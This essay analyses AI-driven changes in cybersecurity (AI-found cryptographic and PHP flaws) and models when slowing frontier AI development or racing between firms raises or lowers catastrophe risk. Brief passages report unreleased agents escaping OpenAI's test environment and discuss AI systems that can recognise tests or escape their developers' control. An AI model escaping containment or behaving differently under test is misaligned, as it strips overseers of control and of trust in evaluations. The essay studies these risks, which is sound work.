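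The result was also easy to check, since anyone can run the attack and see whether it works. A second result from the same project was harder. The model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography, much as it may in alignment research.

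### One attack and three reassurances

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on the work of an unreleased Claude model. Lattice cryptography underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards that organisations are now adopting to protect data from quantum computers. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than those in use. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), that paper lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards rely on. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

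Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, but it expects researchers to improve the attack.

The same research thus gave defenders a warning about one design and reassurance about another, which is useful if they can switch. NIST published the two standards in August 2024. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes a government memo that gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to convert the rest.

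Web traffic has moved faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reported that more than 35 percent of human web traffic at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, used it. By December 2026 the share was 73 percent, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A few companies that run browsers and large networks can switch millions of users at once. Physical devices are harder to switch because some have their cryptography built in, and owners may have to replace those devices.

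Better encryption can come too late to protect secrets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption in 2031 will not protect messages recorded in 2026. The warning became more pressing on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Mowshowitz writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the discoveries are unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. NIST has since promised an earlier date for retiring the older methods.

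### A flaw on most of the world's websites

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers disclosed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server. The security company Calif had found them in early August, partly with OpenAI's models. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, an account from a Czech hosting company, cites a count of three teams finding the flaws within about five weeks.

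Three friendly teams found the flaws within five weeks, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that automated tools may find the same flaws. It is less clear that the overlap helped defenders. The fix came out on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif's discovery, and a hostile team with similar tools could have found the flaws well before then. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, but nobody knows whether the attacker had discovered the flaws or had only heard about them.

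Everyone was supposed to get the fix at the same moment on 22 October. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the flaws' reference numbers leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier, released repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time, giving attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it.

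Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that on the day the official fix was released, more than a third of PHP websites ran versions too old to receive it. Volunteers and hosting companies had to supply their own fixes for those versions. The Czech company Webglobe updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but work on the oldest versions lasted through the following day.

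The damage so far seems small. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though more may come to light. Cloudflare had started blocking attacks about nine hours before the disclosure. The flaws were also hard to exploit on real servers, partly because modern systems randomise where programs sit in memory. The same leak could have done much more harm if the flaws had been easier to exploit.

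### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Statistics on software in general show a similar mixture. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises data from Google's threat analysts, who counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. They saw attackers exploit about 18 flaws a month over that period, up from about 11 in 2025. Zero-days rose more slowly, from 8 a month to 11.

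Google's analysts suggest that most of the growth comes from flaws that are already public, and that AI may be helping attackers turn a published fix into a working attack. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in a BeyondTrust remote-access product, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure.

The security company VulnCheck, which counts exploitation more broadly, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity as saying that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published fell from 29 percent in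 2025 to 23 percent in the first half of 2026.

But defenders have less time after publication. By VulnCheck's count, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, though part of the fall may reflect the larger number of new flaws available to exploit. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. At that pace, the typical organisation would have installed the fix before attacks began when exploitation took 120 days, but not when it took 80. This comparison is rough because the medians come from different data, and other counts look worse for defenders. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within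 a week of disclosure*).

Many flaws stay open far longer. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms studied by the security company Detectify, between 86 and 97 percent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. These figures overstate the typical delay because a count of open flaws misses most of those that firms fix quickly. Customers of the testing company Synack cut their average time to fix a flaw from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026). Companies that pay for regular testing are probably quicker than most, but their improvement shows that the delay can shrink.

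These delays can reverse Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result. Suppose that defenders publish every fix, that attackers learn of the flaw from it, and that only a share w of machines has the fix when an attack comes. The average number of flaws that attackers can use against a machine is then

N · [ a · (1 − d) + d · (1 − w) ]

The first term counts zero-days, and the second counts published flaws that the machine's owner has not yet fixed. The table applies this to the example with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

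| Share of flaws each side finds | All machines have the fixes | 90% have them | 50% have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 54 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If half the machines lack the fixes, a typical machine becomes more than three times as exposed when the share of flaws each side finds rises from a tenth to all of them. The second term is a worst case, because attackers have so far exploited only a small fraction of published flaws. They would exploit more if AI made it easy to turn each fix into an attack.

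Writing the fixes takes time too. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for securing software with AI, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published flaws. Some findings may never need a public record, so the gap may not all be backlog. Still, many of the people who handle such reports work in very small teams. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

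Defenders would be better off if software needed few fixes after its release. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a stated requirement, can rule out whole classes of flaws. In *Black October*, Sundararajan describes how Anthropic applied it to more than 100 open-source software libraries and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers only the requirements that someone thought to state, and it doesn't help old software that nobody updates. But if developers used AI to verify programs before releasing them, more flaws would be resolved without users having to install a fix, as HAWK's was.

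### Why biology may favour attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their general model suggests that defenders win in the long run if a full defence stops an attack at any given point and they have the resources for a full defence at every point. A good vaccine can meet the first condition. The second is much harder, because nobody can list every dangerous pathogen in advance and vaccinate everyone against each one. Cleaner indoor air, protective masks and early detection of outbreaks come closer to meeting it, since each helps against many pathogens, including unknown ones.

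Openness may also work differently in biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers can repair the ones they know about. Nobody can patch the human immune system that way, so publishing a biological weakness may help attackers for years before it helps defenders.

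Having the best AI does not guarantee the best protection. For example, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

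The evidence in biology is much weaker than the exploitation counts in cybersecurity, because biological attacks are too rare to provide similar statistics. How much AI helps attackers also depends on whether it lets untrained people succeed at laboratory work. That takes manual skill as well as knowledge, so a model's scores on biology exams are a poor guide to the danger.

Defences can take much longer to put to use than to design. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, so designing it twice as fast would have saved about a day. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials and the start of mass production, and most of the world's population waited longer still for a first dose of any vaccine.

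### What a fixed delay does to total risk

In the earlier made-up example, the two-year gap between a pathogen and its vaccine carried a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose developing the vaccine takes the first year, and trials, production and distribution take the second.

If all research doubles in speed but the second year of the gap still takes a year, the gap shrinks from 24 months to 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 16 percent. If the second year were also halved, the chance would fall to 11 percent. Even instant vaccine research could not bring it below 11 percent, because the second year would remain.

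Faster research still helps in this example, but each further speed-up helps less. Once research takes almost no time, every new danger brings the same year of exposure. State risk then behaves like transition risk with ζ = 1, because the total depends on how many dangers arrive, not how quickly they arrive.

Faster research raises total risk, with ζ above 1, if the people who install defences can handle only a limited number at a time. This is true even if faster research helps both sides find flaws equally well. A team that can test and install 100 fixes a month keeps up when 90 arrive. If research doubles the number to 180, the backlog grows by 80 a month, and flaws stay open longer and longer. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, which puts this kind of pressure on anyone who maintains software.

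AI can do some of the installation work, such as testing whether a fix breaks other programs. But much of the delay comes from old equipment, limited staff and the need to test a medicine on people before giving it to millions. Organisations can reduce this delay before anyone finds the next danger by retiring unsupported software, turning on automatic updates and building systems whose cryptography is easy to replace. Governments can keep vaccine factories and trial networks ready between epidemics.

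## Would slowing down give safety research time it can use?

Pacing delays the danger itself, whereas preparing defences in advance shortens the wait for protection once a danger appears. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough safety progress at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe, and that this progress takes time. But systems already in use stay dangerous during a delay, so delay helps only if safety research removes more future danger than the wait adds.

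### What a month of delay buys

Gan turns this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a company stops capability research for a month and then carries on at its old pace. The pause lowers cumulative hazard by about

m · X_ahead − δ_wait

Here m is the amount a month of research adds to safety knowledge, Z. X_ahead is the cumulative hazard still to come, and δ_wait is the monthly hazard rate of the system in use during the pause. Safety knowledge scales down all later hazard, so it reduces total hazard more when it arrives earlier.

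The numbers again come from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). In that example, an 18-month takeoff period carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or about 40 percent if independent assessors judge each company's risk and a government caps it. The group gave these figures only as an example and said it was highly uncertain.

Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start gives the 40 percent. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the judgement that slowing down works is an input to the model, the results aren't evidence for it. They show what else follows from that judgement and how much is lost if it is wrong.

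At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, X_ahead is 1.39 and δ_wait is 0.002, so a one-month pause lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.12. The next table shows results for twelve-month pauses, calculated with the exact version of the formula. In every row, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent, and safety research keeps its usual share of compute.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe, pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe, pause at month 16 |
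|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 91% |
| Half the assumed value | 57% | 84% |
| Assumed value | 40% | 77% |
| Twice the assumed value | 17% | 64% |

Under these assumptions, an early pause risks little, because the loss is one percentage point if safety research turns out to be useless. By month 16 the system in use adds about 9 percent a month to the cumulative hazard, and a pause helps only if safety research is more productive than assumed. The break-even date is month 15.9. It moves to month 16.7 if the company gives the idle research chips to safety, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its chips to customers.

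Many people would start with a figure below 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Scaling all hazards down shrinks both terms of the formula by the same factor, so a pause reduces risk by less, but the date at which it stops helping doesn't change.

### How much safety research would be enough?

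Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both that the hazard rate never exceeds a set ceiling and that no capability arrives so late that a rival takes the lead. In the scenario, the ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies combined, and the longest allowed delay is twelve months.

With no safety knowledge, running the last system of the takeoff period would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard rate down to the ceiling, safety knowledge, Z, has to reach ln 57, or 4.05. Safety research has diminishing returns to compute, so giving it every chip the company owns, 20 times its usual share, speeds up learning only 2.74-fold, to 0.236 a month. At that rate, Z takes 17.2 months to reach 4.05.

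The company has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 of allowed delay. That is more than the 17.2 months safety research needs, but the company develops nothing during those 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research for a year and leave capability where it is. Its stock of chips quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at exactly that productivity and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

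Customers get no service for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of what they would otherwise have received over five years. It is hard to see how a company would survive this, let alone keep doubling its compute every six months, as the model assumes under every rule. A milder version has 7.5 months of learning, after which customers get 39 percent of compute, safety research 40 percent and capability research 21 percent. It reduces customers' service by about 4 percent over five years and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, but it exceeds the ceiling if safety research is any less productive than assumed.

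The low figures also assume that early safety knowledge still works on later systems. If half of it became obsolete over the takeoff period, even the version that gives customers nothing would need safety research to be more productive than assumed. Keeping the hazard rate under a ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk either, since a rate of 4.9 percent a month, sustained for 30 months, adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The replay has a much lower chance because its hazard rate stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

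### Taking the compute from customers

A company can also make catastrophe less likely without delaying new capabilities, by moving compute from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same scenario but limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the takeoff period, or roughly two months' worth. Moving that much compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting chance is lower.

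The best plan takes most of this compute early, because safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows and customers lose less while the models are weaker. Also allowing cuts to capability research would improve the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

Customers sometimes lose less if the compute comes from capability research instead. Slowing that research still hurts them, because it delays both better models and the point when research no longer needs its chips. If customers could use those chips straight away, the delay hurts them more than giving up compute now. If the chips would suit customers badly, or if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, slowing the research hurts them less. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.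 If that is typical, compute should come from capability research first.

### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, because going too fast is most dangerous then and smarter systems can help with alignment. Each extra month should therefore be worth more. In Gan's baseline, an earlier pause is better, because with a later one the system in use during the pause is more dangerous and less hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The baseline leaves out any help that smarter systems give to safety research, because it keeps the productivity of that research, q, constant while capability research becomes ten times as productive.

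Gan also tests what happens if q rises or if early safety knowledge becomes obsolete. The next table shows a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its research compute to safety. The chance of catastrophe again starts at 75 percent.

| Safety research over the takeoff period | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe, pause at the best time |
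|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Rising research productivity favours a later pause, but tripling it does not change the best date. A year of research at the start already divides later hazard by about nine, so more productive research can remove little more, and waiting for it leaves the early months unprotected. Waiting is clearly worthwhile only when early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. If developers don't know how q will change, they lose little by pausing early, at least within this range.

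Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a much sharper change once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Safety researchers could then examine it directly and use it as an assistant, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing what AGI will be like. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very fast safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of the cases modelled, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

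The two models differ on how dangerous the system is during the pause. In Gan's, the most advanced system adds state risk for as long as it exists, which is why late pauses do badly. In Bostrom's main model, the system does no harm until its developers deploy it. A late pause therefore requires that developers can contain the system while they study it. Unreleased agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt that developers can contain such systems reliably yet.

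Bostrom also models a developer who tests the system repeatedly during the pause, deploying it sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This policy does better than any deployment date fixed in advance. It requires tests that the system can't recognize as tests, and a developer willing to delay deployment if the system fails.

### How long is the wait worth?

Bostrom measures success by how long people alive today can expect to live, and about 170,000 of them die every day. This measure affects the answer more than any detail about safety research. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence, if it goes well, would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance that it kills everyone, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

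If safety work lowers that chance over time, some delay may be better. The next table applies Bostrom's simple model to a launch that would carry a 20 percent risk today. The middle column counts ordinary deaths against waiting. The last column instead shows the wait that gives humanity the best chance of surviving, assuming that other dangers carry a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and that a successful launch removes them.

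| Share of the launch risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait for the lifespans of people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 99% | 9 months | 18 months |

In the middle column, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because people die during the wait while safety barely improves. Very fast progress also favours an early launch because the risk is soon low enough. The two columns differ most when progress is slow, so someone who favours a delay of decades and someone who favours launching now could agree about every fact in the model.

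The last column uses a rule from Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which is to wait until the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster, in percentage terms, than the background hazard rate. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even by this standard. In the table, the risk left at launch is 9 percent in the first row and below 1 percent in the others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes the same comparison without numbers and argues that delay tends to lower total risk if AI is dangerous relative to all the other dangers superintelligence might protect against.

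In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises against fixating on the numbers and says the analysis leaves out the goal of minimising existential risk. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, still reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. Judging by the survival column, much of this dispute is probably about whose interests count, though the two may also disagree about how likely disaster is.

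### What people have proposed

In July 2026, employees of US AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatories according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan think it is still unclear how much automation will speed up AI progress, but they favour cheap preparations now so that slowing down is an option if the danger proves serious.

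The AI Futures Project responded with four rules that a government could apply to its own companies:

- a temporary pause, with all compute going to customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research;
- a ban on using AI models for AI research until, say, nine months after their training ends;
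- a cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research would tempt them to relabel capability research as safety research. The group proposes making them publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, so that a company that used it to improve its own models would also help its competitors.

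Gan compared versions of these rules, most of them set to cause about a year's delay, under ten assumptions about how safety research works. In every case, minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and so did a pause that moved research compute to safety, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the risk cap ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the effect of the ban on new models ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Both the cap and the ban put most of their delay late in the takeoff period, which is a disadvantage unless safety research improves along with capability.

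In the group's larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor says the plan is compatible with rapid growth, because existing AI could drive years of innovation in the meantime, but compares the plan's picture of world leaders cooperating to a fairy tale.

Company leaders have moved in the same direction. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. He also wrote that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic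 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The stated reason is that current models already offer rich insight into how AI goes wrong. If so, q is high now, and extra time early on would be valuable.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The article also quotes a member of Congress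 who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful to control.

In Gan's scenario, a complete 90-day halt at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 66 percent. The proposed wait is weaker, since people and older models would continue the research, but it would apply again to each new model. For now, Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. It will not use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumes, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

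Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the aims of the plan but doubts they would constrain a company determined to get around them. For example, it is hard to specify a risk report that such a company could not game. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely or would notice in time if it couldn't.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

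Chip factories could keep running during a pause on AI development. When the pause ends, companies may have far more compute than before and advance much faster than they would have without the pause. People in the field call this an overhang.

In Gan's model, an overhang can lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start and learns nothing about safety, while its compute quadruples. The wait adds 0.03 to cumulative hazard, but the company then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.20. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the wait adds more hazard than the faster progress removes.

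This result assumes that each step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed, so that ζ, the exponent on the pace of progress, is 1. If each step became more dangerous in proportion to the pace (ζ = 2), the same pause would raise the chance to about 78 percent. Bostrom fears something like this, and adds that a sudden jump would leave the world without experience of living with weaker systems.

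A rule can remove the problem by limiting speed after the pause as well as during it. Learning first and then replaying does this, since the company returns to its old pace and the extra chips go to safety research. But a regulator would have to enforce the limit just when companies had the most unused compute. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project went further and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international agreement that might collapse.

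Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later pause that they need. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight, and a temporary pause could become permanent. The AI Futures Project sees advantages in starting early, because a mild slowdown now would set a precedent and give regulators practice. Its members are confident that AI development should slow sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether it should do so today.

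### How long would rivals allow?

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone else will catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies now learn much of what they know from American models and algorithms, so a US slowdown would slow them too. Slowing down might even lengthen the lead if US companies used the time to secure their systems, since the US gains no lead from a model that China can steal.

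Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, that can check on one another (Quartz, 2026). In the first political reactions, President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

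If a government acting alone can delay for only a year without losing its lead, how much safety it can promise depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set the risk ceiling so that staying under it takes exactly twelve months of delay at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity it takes 25 months, and at a quarter, 52. A government that limits compute instead of risk knows in advance how much of its lead it will use, but not how much safety it will gain. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could allow a delay of years and possibly decades, which would leave enough time even if safety research is much less productive than hoped.

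## How does competition change the balance between speed and safety?

The models so far have a single decision-maker, who bears all the danger and gets all the benefit. In a race, each developer gains by finishing first, while a catastrophe harms everyone, including developers who were careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) first modelled this problem for AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

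safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the gap in capability between the best team and the next. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would cut its own safety in order to overtake.

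*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that more capable firms probably give up a smaller proportion of their speed to reach a given level of safety. If AI doubled every team's capability and each level of safety still required giving up the same amount of speed, the lead would double, and the leader in the example could choose a safety level of 0.8.

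### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

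A simplified race with made-up numbers reproduces these results. N firms share a pool of resources equally, and the whole pool would produce AGI in 20 months on average if they spent it all on speed. Each firm spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of finishing first is proportional to its spending on speed, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability x. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. If all firms choose the same x, each can expect this much when AGI arrives:

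(1 − x)/N − x

Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. The table shows the choices that no firm would gain by changing on its own, first with the original resources and then with ten times as much.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Chance of catastrophe, 10 times the resources | Average wait, 10 times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 10 years | 8% | 2.2 years |
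| 2 | 23% | 7.3 years | 21% | 10 months |
| 3 | 25% | 6.7 years | 25% | 8 months |
| 6 | 27% | 6.1 years | 29% | 7 months |

The critical number of firms here is three, at which the expected payoff is zero. With six firms it is negative, but they keep racing because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of the prize and still face the danger from the other five. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result from investment theory and calls the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

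Extra resources bring AGI forward in every row, but they lower the chance of catastrophe with one or two firms and raise it with six. This is because moving resources from speed to safety delays AGI, and extra resources shorten that delay. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it sooner, so they choose more safety when the delay is shorter. For firms that expect to lose from AGI, the delay is one of the benefits of safety, so shortening it leads them to choose less.

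AI that makes every researcher more productive has the same effect as extra resources if it helps safety as much as speed. It would then make AGI's arrival safer in an industry with few firms and more dangerous in one with many. Nobody knows whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, because that depends on how much companies expect to gain from winning and lose from a catastrophe. If AI helps speed more than safety, the same share of resources devoted to safety also provides less protection.

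These results suggest a combination of policies. Dziuda proposes limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. But the effect of the number of firms depends on the model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), firms compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless.

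### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment shows whether a system is safe, while private testing gives only an imperfect signal. A firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market. The two systems tend to have the same flaws because AI companies build on similar methods.

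This similarity has two opposite effects. If a firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm will face a strong competitor, which makes a head start more valuable. That encourages premature deployment. But a firm can also learn more about its own system by watching its rival's, which encourages it to wait and let the rival take the risk. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to too little deployment. At still higher risk, neither firm deploys early, just as they wouldn't if they cooperated.

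"Too little" here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profits. If a catastrophe would greatly harm society, society usually does best when both firms wait. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent any further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control. The incentive to learn from rivals therefore offers little protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

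### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition to the takeoff scenario from earlier, in which a single developer faced a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Three companies now each choose the share of compute that goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it would reduce cumulative hazard X, when all companies delay, by at least

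N·ρ + (N−1)·c·π

Here N is the number of companies, ρ is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^c. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. With Gan's values, the first term is 0.0075 and the second is 0.075, so the total is about 0.083. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, they would jointly accept any month of delay that lowered X by as little as 0.0025.

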